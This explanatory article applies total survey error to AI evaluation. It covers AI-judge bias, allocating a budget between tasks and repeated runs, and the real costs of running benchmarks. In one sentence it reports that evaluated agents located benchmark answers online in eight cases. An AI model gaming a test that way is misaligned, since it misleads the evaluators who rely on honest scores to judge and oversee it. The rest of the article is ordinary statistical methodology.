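# Budget Constraints and Error Tradeoffs in Large-Scale AI Evaluation

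## What is total survey error, and how does it apply to AI evaluation?

Total survey error is the combined error from all the sources that can make a survey estimate differ from the true value. Survey statisticians also use the term for a planning method in which the designer lists the sources of error, works out what it costs to reduce each one, and chooses the design with the smallest total error for the money. AI evaluators face the same problem. They give a model a set of tasks, score each attempt and report an average, and money spent on one part of that process can't be spent on the others.

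An evaluator who wants to know how often a model answers a certain kind of medical question correctly might be able to afford 2,000 answers graded by an AI judge (a language model used as a scorer) or 200 graded by physicians. The first design gives an average that varies less from sample to sample. But if the AI judge tends to accept answers that a physician would reject, the average will be too high, and adding more answers will not correct it. The choice between the designs therefore depends on the size of that tendency, which ordinary sampling theory does not cover.

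### From sampling theory to total error

In the early 1930s, statisticians still disagreed about how to sample a population. Some drew units at random, while others practised purposive selection, picking groups by hand so that the sample matched the population on known characteristics. In *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, Fienberg and Tanur (1995) recount a famous case in which the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani kept the 1921 census records of 29 of Italy's 214 districts. They had chosen the districts to match the country on seven characteristics, but then found that the sample differed substantially from the country on others.

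The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman examined the case in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society. He showed that the Italian method gives unbiased estimates only under assumptions that the Italian data did not meet. Random draws within strata (non-overlapping subgroups of the population) need no such assumptions. The paper also introduced the confidence interval and gave a rule for dividing a sample among strata. Its starting point was economic, because results were due within months and there was "neither time nor money for an exhaustive research".

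Neyman's theory dealt with sampling error, which comes from observing only part of a population. It worked as long as every other error was very small, a condition that statisticians questioned early on, according to Lyberg's lecture on the history of the field, *Total Error* (2019). In 1944 W. Edwards Deming listed 13 factors that affect the usefulness of a survey, including nonresponse, interviewer effects and processing mistakes. Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and colleagues at the US Census Bureau then built mathematical models of errors in respondents' answers. Robert Groves's *Survey Errors and Survey Costs* (1989) considered four kinds of error (coverage, nonresponse, sampling and measurement) together with the cost of reducing each. By the time of Groves and Lyberg's *Total survey error* (2010), the framework had become the central organizing structure of survey methodology. Researchers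 have since applied it beyond surveys. *Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) includes chapters on measuring opinion from Twitter and on big data.

The design rule is short. Among the designs that the budget allows, choose the one with the smallest total error.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Applying the rule takes a single measure of total error. Let the target quantity, the exact number that the evaluation is meant to estimate, be $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate. Imagine repeating the whole evaluation many times with fresh random samples. The bias is the average of the estimates minus $\theta$. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root is the standard error. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it splits exactly in two:

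$$E(\hat\theta-\theta)^2 = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose, in the medical example, that the physicians always grade correctly, that the evaluator draws the questions at random, and that the model's true success rate is 60%. The AI judge passes 65% of answers, a bias of 5 percentage points. The variance of a share $p$ estimated from $n$ answers is $p(1-p)/n$, which gives these results:

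| Design | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Mean squared error | Its square root (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 answers, AI judge | 5 | 1.07 | 26.1 | 5.1 |
| 20,000 answers, AI judge | 5 | 0.34 | 25.1 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 answers, better AI judge | 2 | 1.09 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 200 answers, physicians | 0 | 3.46 | 12.0 | 3.5 |

The physicians' total error is lower than the first judge's but higher than the better judge's. The two designs have equal total error when the judge's bias is about 3.3 points. Using ten times as many answers with the first judge barely reduces its error, because nearly all of that error is bias.

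Reporting only the standard error makes matters worse. A 95% confidence interval built around the first judge's 2,000 scores extends about two points on either side, and it would contain the true 60% in roughly 0.3% of evaluations. This percentage is the interval coverage, and it should be 95%. Marella (2007) explains in *Errors Depending on Costs in Sample Surveys* that sampling variance is only a lower bound on total error, and that a measurement bias would remain unchanged even in a census of the whole population.

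### The sources of error and their counterparts

Lyberg rates how likely each source of error is to add variance or bias to a typical survey. The table lists those ratings beside each source's nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation. The ratings are judgements about surveys, so they are only a first guess for AI evaluations.

| Source | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | Risk of variance | Risk of bias |
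|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The score reflects something other than the ability of interest | Low | High |
| Coverage | The task collection omits part of the intended use | Low | High |
| Sampling | The evaluator runs only some of the possible tasks | High | Low |
| Nonresponse | Runs crash, time out or end in refusal | Medium | High |
| Measurement | The scorer gives the wrong score | High | High |
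| Processing | Software misreads or loses a good answer | High | High |

Sampling is the only error source in the table with a low risk of bias, and it is the one that adding tasks reduces most directly.

Specification error occurs when a study measures something other than what it is meant to measure. A survey has this error if it uses a question about wages to measure income, and an AI evaluation has it if it uses a multiple-choice medical exam to measure how well a model would care for patients. A subtler form involves the choice of which quantity to estimate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. The same result can be a precise estimate of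 the first but an imprecise estimate of the second.

Coverage error arises when the list a sample is drawn from leaves out part of the population. An online survey misses people without internet access, and a coding benchmark built from popular Python projects misses most other code. The scorers can be unrepresentative too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that both the model outputs and the human raters in a laboratory test may differ from those in deployment. From here on, task coverage means how fully the tasks represent what the evaluation is meant to measure.

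Sampling error depends on the target. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) treats a benchmark as a finite population and the average score over all its tasks as the target. Running every task then removes the error from the choice of tasks, although the model may still succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. If the target is instead the average score over all tasks of that kind, the benchmark is itself a sample, and running it in full does not remove the sampling error.

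In AI evaluation, the counterpart of survey nonresponse is a missing result, meaning a planned run or score that yields no usable outcome. The harness (the software that gives the model its instructions and tools) may crash, or the model may refuse. Missing results bias an estimate when the runs that fail differ from the runs that finish, and the bias grows with the share missing. In a safety test, Messing crossed 36 prompts with four models and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items with a safe rate of 94%. Counting all three as unsafe would have lowered the rate to about 92%, and counting them as safe would have left it near 94%, so dropping them could make little difference. Dropping missing results would matter much more in an evaluation where a fifth of the runs fail.

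Measurement error is the gap between the score a run receives and the score it deserves. Sometimes the fault lies in the task. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistical patterns in models' answers to find invalid questions, and concludes that expert authorship does not guarantee a benchmark's quality. Marella writes each recorded answer as the true value plus a systematic error plus a random one. Random errors cancel in a large average if they are independent, but answers collected by the same interviewer tend to err in the same direction. When $n$ random errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

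$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\sigma^2.$$

The second term does not vanish as $n$ grows. With $\rho$ at only 0.01, the errors in 2,000 scores cancel only as much as 95 independent errors would. Using a single AI judge is like having one interviewer conduct every interview in a survey. This concern motivates Messing's "total evaluation error" framework, which is named after total survey error and splits score variation among judges, prompts and other choices.

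Processing error occurs after an answer has been collected. In surveys, clerks mistype figures or apply the wrong weights. In an AI evaluation, a parser that expects a bare letter may reject a correct answer in brackets, or a script may average over the wrong denominator. These errors are often easy to fix, and they can affect one model's answer format much more than another's.

### Where the analogy is loose

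Survey researchers estimate the noise in answers by interviewing people a second time, but Lyberg notes that basic reinterview schemes did not work as intended. People remember what they said, and some people's circumstances change between interviews. AI evaluators can measure this variation more directly, by giving the same model the same task a hundred times with no memory carried over between runs. However, repetition measures only chance variation, so it does not reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time.

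Surveys have an advantage over AI evaluations in sampling. A national survey starts from a defined population and draws from it with known probabilities. Most benchmarks are collections of whatever tasks their builders could find, write or check, and there is no list of "all software engineering tasks" to draw from. An evaluator can still sample at random within a benchmark, as Kawano and colleagues recommend, but often the data have already been selected. In deployed products, for instance, human graders tend to see conversations that were flagged or led to a complaint.

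Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of such selection on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they received from language models from 1 to 100. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then analysed the samples as if they had been drawn at random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, while the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage fell well below 95%. Gini and Galvani had the same difficulty with a much smaller sample. The labelled sample alone gave no way to detect the bias.

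Unlike survey designers, who can usually treat sources of error as facts about the world, AI evaluators have to allow for developers who benefit from those errors. A developer may tune a model to a known benchmark, or try several versions and publish the best score. Messing cites evidence of the second practice on public leaderboards. This practice turns variance into bias. If a developer tests ten equally good versions with independent errors, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the truth, or more than five points with the 200 physician-graded answers in the earlier example.

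### Dividing a budget: the square-root rule

Suppose the variance of an estimate is a sum of terms $a_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of units of kind $k$ that the evaluator buys and $a_k$ measures how much that kind contributes. The kinds might be tasks from different domains. Each unit of kind $k$ costs $c_k$, and the total budget is $B$. The problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_k \frac{a_k}{n_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k n_k = B.$$

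One more unit of kind $k$ lowers the variance by about $a_k/n_k^2$ and costs $c_k$, so the reduction per unit of money is $a_k/(c_k n_k^2)$. At the best division this figure must be the same for every kind. Otherwise the evaluator could move money from a kind where it buys little to one where it buys more. Setting the figure equal to a constant and solving for $n_k$ gives

$$n_k \propto \sqrt{\frac{a_k}{c_k}}, \qquad n_k = B\,\frac{\sqrt{a_k/c_k}}{\sum_j \sqrt{a_j c_j}}, \qquad \text{smallest variance} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sqrt{a_k c_k}\right)^2}{B}.$$

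Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, gives another proof of the result, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any choice of the $n_k$, the product of variance and cost is at least $(\sum_k\sqrt{a_k c_k})^2$, with equality only when $n_k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_k/c_k}$. Because of the square root, a kind of task that costs four times as much gets half as many units, not a quarter, other things equal.

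For a population divided into strata, let $W_k$ be the weight of stratum $k$ and $S_k$ the standard deviation of scores within it. Then $a_k = W_k^2S_k^2$, and the rule becomes $n_k \propto W_kS_k/\sqrt{c_k}$. With equal costs this is Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Neyman derived it for a fixed total sample, without unit costs. Fienberg and Tanur point out that Alexander Tchouproff had reached the idea in 1923, and Neyman's paper did not mention this earlier work.

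For example, an evaluation might cover two equally weighted domains. In the first, scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, as when a model passes half the tasks, and each task costs 1 unit. In the second, the standard deviation is 0.2, as when the pass rate is about 96%, and each task costs 4 units. The equal weights cancel, so the sample sizes are in the ratio $0.5/\sqrt{1}$ to $0.2/\sqrt{4}$, or 5 to 1. A budget of 900 units covers 500 tasks from the first domain and 100 from the second, which gives the overall average a standard error of 1.5 points.

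Equal numbers of tasks, 180 from each domain, would give a standard error of 2.0 points. Matching the best design's precision with equal numbers would take a budget of about 1,610 units. Equal spending, with 450 units on each domain, does far better and gives a variance only about 1% above the minimum. Variance changes little near the optimum, so an evaluator who gets the ratio roughly right gets most of the benefit.

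Cochran illustrates the same point by estimating the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities form one stratum and the other 48 form the second. A simple random sample has a standard error of 2.37 million people. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its number of cities reduces that to 1.37 million, and taking 12 cities from each reduces it to 1.04 million. This equal split is almost exactly Neyman allocation, because the large cities vary much more in size than the others.

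Gains in AI evaluation look smaller so far. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped test questions by how much a surrogate model's answers varied in meaning, then compared ways of dividing a labelling budget among the groups. Equal and proportional division reduced mean squared error to about 91% of its level under plain random sampling, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the Neyman result is equivalent to getting about a fifth more labels for the same money. That is useful, but it does not correct bad scoring.

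The rule also requires the standard deviations, which nobody knows before the evaluation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes estimating them with a pilot, a small first round that runs every question a few times. Small pilots can give misleading estimates. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, there is a 37% chance that three pilot runs will all get the same score. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule assigns that question no further runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise from a small pilot can make the estimated allocation worse than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) addresses the problem by revising the allocation as scores arrive, while accounting for the remaining uncertainty in each estimate. Neyman gave a similar warning in 1934 and advised sampling in proportion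 to stratum size when good information on the spread was lacking.

Bias does not have the form $a_k/n_k$, so no choice of $n_k$ removes it. Marella therefore lets the designer jointly choose how many units to sample and how much to spend on each one to raise the response rate and improve the measurement. Spending more per unit means sampling fewer units. Choosing between physicians and the AI judge is a problem of this kind, and solving it requires an estimate of how fast the bias falls as spending per answer rises.

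### Most of the components go unmeasured

Such estimates are rare even in survey research. Groves and Lyberg concede that measuring the separate error components places large demands on a survey's design, and that most surveys do not attempt it. They see the framework's lasting value in planning, where it makes designers weigh costs against several kinds of error. Lyberg was blunter in 2019: "No producer measures error components routinely". According to Lyberg, no one knows how to divide resources between measuring errors and reducing them either.

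AI evaluators have less excuse, since they can make many of the repeat measurements they need by calling a model again. Yet Messing surveyed ten AI benchmarks and found that none separated out the variance due to prompt wording, sampling temperature (which controls randomness in a model's output) and the interactions between such choices.

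## What does an evaluation cost?

To apply the square-root rule, an evaluator needs to know how much each kind of unit contributes to the variance and what it costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) says that evaluations of AI agents (models that work through a job in many steps, using tools) rarely report costs.

### The cost function

Suppose an evaluator tests $M$ models on $n$ tasks, with $r$ runs of each task per model and $s$ scores per run. People also attempt each task $h$ times for comparison, and experts label $L$ of the runs. The total cost is roughly

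$$C = F + M c_{\text{setup}} + n\,(c_{\text{task}} + h\,c_{\text{human}}) + M n r\,(c_{\text{run}} + s\,c_{\text{score}}) + L\,c_{\text{label}}.$$

| Term | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | Building the harness and getting the benchmark to work | Number of benchmarks |
| $M c_{\text{setup}}$ | Connecting each model and fixing faults | Models |
| $n c_{\text{task}}$ | Writing, checking or licensing tasks | Tasks |
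| $n h c_{\text{human}}$ | Human baselines | Tasks and human attempts |
| $M n r c_{\text{run}}$ | Tokens and computer time | Models, tasks and runs |
| $M n r s c_{\text{score}}$ | Test code, AI judges or human graders | Models, tasks, runs and scores per run |
| $L c_{\text{label}}$ | Expert labels | Labels, and usually models |

The number of expert labels needed usually grows with the number of models, because an AI judge may be lenient with one model and strict with another. Labels on the first model's answers are then of little use for estimating the judge's error on the second's.

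The square-root rule uses the cost of adding one more task or run. A new task costs $c_{\text{task}} + h c_{\text{human}} + Mr(c_{\text{run}} + s c_{\text{score}})$, while one more run of an existing task on every model costs only $M(c_{\text{run}} + s c_{\text{score}})$. Engineering and set-up costs don't affect this comparison, so the evaluator subtracts them from the budget before dividing the rest.

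Suppose a task costs $300 to write and $200 for its human baseline, each scored run costs $5, and ten models attempt each task once. Adding a new task then costs $550, while running all ten models again on an existing task costs $50. Someone who downloads the finished benchmark pays $50 in either case. The benchmark's builder and its later users should therefore choose different designs, even if their variance components are identical.

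Some of the one-off costs are large. RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems from the evaluation group METR, has a human baseline of 71 expert attempts, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Each attempt had a limit of eight hours, so the baseline took up to 568 hours of skilled work, though evaluators can reuse it for every later model.

Engineering is harder to price because it is mostly staff time. Setting up a single benchmark could take Kapoor and colleagues a person-week before they built a shared harness, and now takes hours. Connecting a model can also be slow. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, describes evaluators trying one outside provider of an open model after another until they can reproduce a known score. Mistakes at this stage waste money later spent on runs. Kapoor and colleagues had already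 paid for runs on a customer-service benchmark when they found that the harness gave the agent actual benchmark examples, and they had to discard the results.

### What runs and scores cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the most detailed public account of run costs. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Costs varied widely between benchmarks. Running one agent through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, cost over $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project. When evaluators skip runs to save money, the most expensive models are the most likely to be missing from the comparison.

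Costs vary as much within a benchmark. On the April 2026 leaderboard for GAIA, whose questions require web search and reasoning, the cost of one evaluation ranged from $7.80 to $2,829, a more than 360-fold difference. This is partly because providers charge different prices for tokens, the word fragments that models process. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The harness also affects the cost because it determines how many tokens an agent uses. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the $2,829 figure does not account for caching discounts, which providers give on input they have recently processed.

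Hugging Face's survey gives these costs for running one agent through a benchmark once. The cost per task rises steeply as tasks become more like real work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one evaluation | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data analyses | $0.19–$77 | $0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5–$1,610 | $5 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4–$1,600 | $32 |
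| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning contests | about $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers | about $9,500 | $475 |

In MLE-bench, half the cost is for graphics processors (GPUs), because the agent has to train its own models for up to 24 hours per contest. Lower token prices would not reduce the GPU cost.

The choice of scorer can more than double the cost of running PaperBench. An agent has to reproduce the results of 20 papers from scratch, and an AI judge then checks the work against rubrics containing 8,316 criteria in total. Hugging Face estimates that running the agent with OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper in API charges (payments to the model's provider), or $8,000 for the set. Grading with the smaller o3-mini adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 for the set, which is about a seventh of the combined cost. Grading with o1 would instead add about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for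 the set, roughly twice the cost of the runs themselves. The combined cost would then be $24,600, enough for about two and a half complete evaluations with o3-mini as the judge. Whether o1 is worth the extra money depends on how much bias it removes from the grading.

Scoring with code is usually cheaper. In *Video2World* (2026), nine agents each built interactive simulations from 222 videos. The runs cost about $9,700 in API charges, and scoring took 286 GPU-hours. Even at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for an H100, a high-end GPU, scoring would have added only about $715. Scoring time per task varied little between agents, from 7.4 to 10.1 minutes, whereas two of the nine agents accounted for 63% of the API bill. The cost function therefore needs a separate $c_{\text{run}}$ for each model, but a single $c_{\text{score}}$ may be enough.

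### What the newest models cost

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis includes nine tests in its Intelligence Index as of late 2026, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The tests contain 5,156 tasks in total, and the firm runs each task one to five times, for 6,252 runs per model. The firm's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that testing that model on the previous version of the index in September 2026 cost a total of $8,708.

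The most expensive recent case is Claude Fable 5.2, the top-scoring model in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 275 million output tokens and 28.3 billion input tokens, but no total cost. At list prices, the output comes to $11,000. If all the input qualified for the 98% caching discount, it would add about $4,500, so the evaluation cost roughly $15,500 or more. Without caching, the input would have cost $226,000.

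The same page gives a cost of $26.54 per task. This is a weighted average in which Artificial Analysis weights each test's cost by its share of the index, so multiplying it by the 5,156 tasks, which gives about $137,000, does not produce the total bill. The 3,000 questions in the firm's knowledge test make up 58% of the tasks but carry only 15% of the weight, so the average mostly reflects long agent jobs. The firm has also changed its definition, and in June 2026 it was dividing the total cost by the number of tasks, without weights. In early September it reported a cost of $3.76 per task for Claude Fable 5.1, and in late October, after it had changed the mix of tests, the figure was $13.04. Anyone entering a published price into a cost function has to check what it averages over.

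### Paying more for the same score

More expensive agent runs often score no higher than cheaper ones. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness, and it completed 40% of the tasks. GPT-5 in another harness completed 42% for $171. With 300 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but the extra $1,400 produced no visible gain. On GAIA, Hugging Face reports a gap too wide to be due to chance, with one agent scoring 28.5% for $2,828 and another scoring 57.6% for $1,686.

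The most expensive model was the most accurate on only one of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also compared higher and lower reasoning settings of the same model in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

Newer results cast doubt on that last finding. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in October, the model scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Differences between developers persist, however. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at an eighth of the cost. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, two models scored 60% and 59%, although the first made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

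Price is thus a poor guide to ability, but it should affect how many times an evaluator runs each agent. Suppose an evaluator compares two agents on a fixed set of tasks, and their scores vary equally from run to run. If one agent costs nine times as much per run, the evaluator should, by the square-root rule, run the cheaper agent three times for each run of the other.

### Falling prices and rising bills

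The price of reaching a given level of performance is falling fast. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found 13-fold. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, for an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

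Evaluators see little of this saving, because they mostly want to test the newest models on tasks that older models could not do. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Costs are rising for the top models. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 scoring 5.7% higher. Claude Fable 5.2 cost twice as much per task in November as Claude Fable 5.1 did in October.

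Evaluation could already be expensive in 2022, when the HELM project put 30 language models through 42 sets of questions and other text tasks. API charges ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, and Hugging Face puts the whole project's cost at roughly $100,000.

An AI judge that only compares an answer with a key needs a fixed level of ability, so $c_{\text{score}}$ should fall each year, while $c_{\text{run}}$ for the newest model does not. The savings are smaller where grading itself is hard, as in PaperBench.

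Waiting would make most evaluations cheaper. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a score that costs $15,500 to reproduce today would cost about $1,200 in a year. Cottier argues that by then the capability will be cheap for everyone else too. He estimates that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, and it is valuable because it shows what many people will soon be able to do.

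### Repetition, and who can afford it

Most of the prices above are for a single run of each task. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs for every combination of model and benchmark would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. One agent's PaperBench evaluation would go from $9,500 to $76,000. Repetition multiplies only the run and score terms, so it is relatively cheap for an evaluator whose main expense was writing the tasks, but it multiplies nearly the whole bill for anyone using a ready-made benchmark. When Epoch AI compared providers of open models, it averaged four runs per question set instead of the usual 8 to 32 "for cost reasons".

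Developers' costs multiply in a similar way, because every new version of a product is another model to test. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a software benchmark, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. At that price, two dozen passes during development would cost over $50,000. Using fewer tasks reduces the cost. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a cost of $41 to $80 for a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with about $225 for all of them.

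A university group with $10,000 could run one agent through PaperBench once, but couldn't afford to run a second for comparison. Hugging Face estimates that a publishable comparison of six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. Outside auditors have the same problem, and a noisy result is especially awkward for them because the developer may dispute their findings. If only developers can afford precise measurements, outsiders will have to rely on the developers' figures.

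Donated access lowers the cost of an evaluation but raises a question about the evaluators' independence. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues API credits to evaluate its models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, paid for Epoch AI's experiments on its platform, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.

### Sharing run-level results

Evaluators could also save money by not paying for the same runs twice. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each buying overlapping evaluations because earlier results are available only as a single accuracy figure. Run-level data would record the model, harness, task, score and cost of every run. Kapoor and colleagues published all of their agents' logs, which other researchers have used. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studied 242 agent evaluations that had cost about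 $46,000 in total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used a later version of the data, with 29,923 runs of 54 models, to help separate the effects of models, harnesses and benchmarks.

Instead of running a pilot, an evaluator can also test a design on old runs before spending anything. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) replays past results from software agents as if an evaluator were buying them one at a time, with budgets from 1% to 25% of the full cost.

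A Hugging Face post claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. The post offers no calculation, and it promotes a particular format for sharing data. Old results also lose value because some providers change the model behind a name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that many combinations of model, harness and benchmark have no results to reuse because nobody has paid to run them.

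Publishing full transcripts is risky because they could expose benchmark answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had located a benchmark's answers online. Evaluators with private tasks can publish scores and costs identified by task number, without the task text. These data are enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from tasks and how much from repeated runs.

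## Is it better to test more tasks or repeat each task?

A model's score can vary for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, so the score depends on which tasks the evaluator picked. A model may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Adding tasks reduces the error from both sources, while repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from differences between runs. Repeating tasks can still be better, because a new task may cost a hundred times as much as another run, and some evaluators only want to know how a model performs on the tasks they already have.

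### Between-task and within-task variance

Suppose a model passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently on each run. The between-task variance, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of $p_i$ across all tasks of the kind that interests the evaluator. The within-task variance, $\sigma_w^2$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single pass-or-fail run. If the evaluator picks $n$ tasks at random and runs each one $r$ times, the average score has variance

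$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this textbook result to language models, treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger unseen population. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, point out that when the total number of runs, $nr$, is fixed, the second term is the same for every design. Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the runs, and the best division uses as many different tasks as possible.

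For example, suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of passing each task in one half of the set and a 0.1 chance of passing each task in the other half. The average is 0.5 and every $p_i$ lies 0.4 away from it, so $\sigma_b^2 = 0.16$. Every task has $p_i(1-p_i) = 0.09$, so $\sigma_w^2 = 0.09$. The table gives the standard error for three designs, first when the target is the average over all tasks of this kind, and then when it is the average over only the tasks in the evaluation.

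| Design | Total runs | Standard error, all tasks of this kind (points) | Standard error, these tasks only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 tasks, four times each | 400 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Quadrupling the runs on the same 100 tasks lowers the first error from 5.0 points to 4.3. No number of repeats could bring it below 4.0, because repeats don't reduce the first term of the formula. Spending the same money on 300 new tasks halves the error to 2.5 points.

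*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen et al., 2026) measured this limit on real results. The study tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of $1+\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$. For the typical model this factor was 1.34, so repetition could narrow a confidence interval by at most 14%. The highest factor was 1.71, which would narrow the interval by at most 23%. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition had little run-to-run variation to average out.

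That result depends on the benchmark and the settings. Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature of 0.3, and warn that repeating tasks would probably reduce the variance more at a higher temperature. Miller's textbook illustration, in which $p_i$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, has twice as much variance within tasks as between them. In that case, two runs per task give a third less total variance than one run would, and six give five ninths less.

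Agents can vary even more. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two search agents 64 times on each GAIA question. The between-task share of the variance ranged from 30% to 77%, with the rest coming from differences between runs. The share was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it scored 6.6% on average. GPT-5 averaged 44% on the same questions, and its between-task share was 63%. An evaluator therefore can't safely reuse another model's variance components, even on the same benchmark.

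### The best number of runs per task

So far each run has had the same price whether or not the task was new. Let $c_t$ be the fixed cost of adding a task, such as writing it and collecting a human baseline, and let $c_r$ be the cost of each scored run. The square-root rule covers this case if the evaluator treats tasks and runs as two kinds of unit. The number of tasks should be proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma_b^2/c_t}$ and the total number of runs to $\sqrt{\sigma_w^2/c_r}$. Dividing the second by the first gives the best number of runs per task:

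$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_r}}.$$

If new tasks are free and plentiful, $c_t$ and $r^*$ are both zero. But each task needs at least one run, so the best design runs every task once. Repeats become worthwhile as tasks become more expensive or the model becomes less consistent.

In the earlier example, a benchmark's builder pays $500 for each new task and $50 to run it once on all ten models. With variance components of 0.16 and 0.09, $r^*$ is 2.4. If the builder were testing only one model, at $5 a run, $r^*$ would be 7.5. Someone who downloads the finished benchmark pays no fixed cost and should run every task once before repeating any.

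The number of runs per task must be a whole number, so the builder has to round $r^*$. Two runs are better than one when $(r^*)^2$ is above 2, and three are better than two when it is above 6. With ten models, $(r^*)^2$ is 5.6, so two runs are marginally better than three. A single run per task would make the standard error about 6% larger for the same money.

Zhou and colleagues estimate a typical $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ of 0.28 for their coding problems. At that ratio, two runs per problem are better than one when a new problem costs more than about seven runs, and their five-run design is best when a new problem costs about 88 runs. The penalty for misjudging this cost is small. Five runs would give an interval 1.3% wider than the best design's if problems cost ten times as much as that, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

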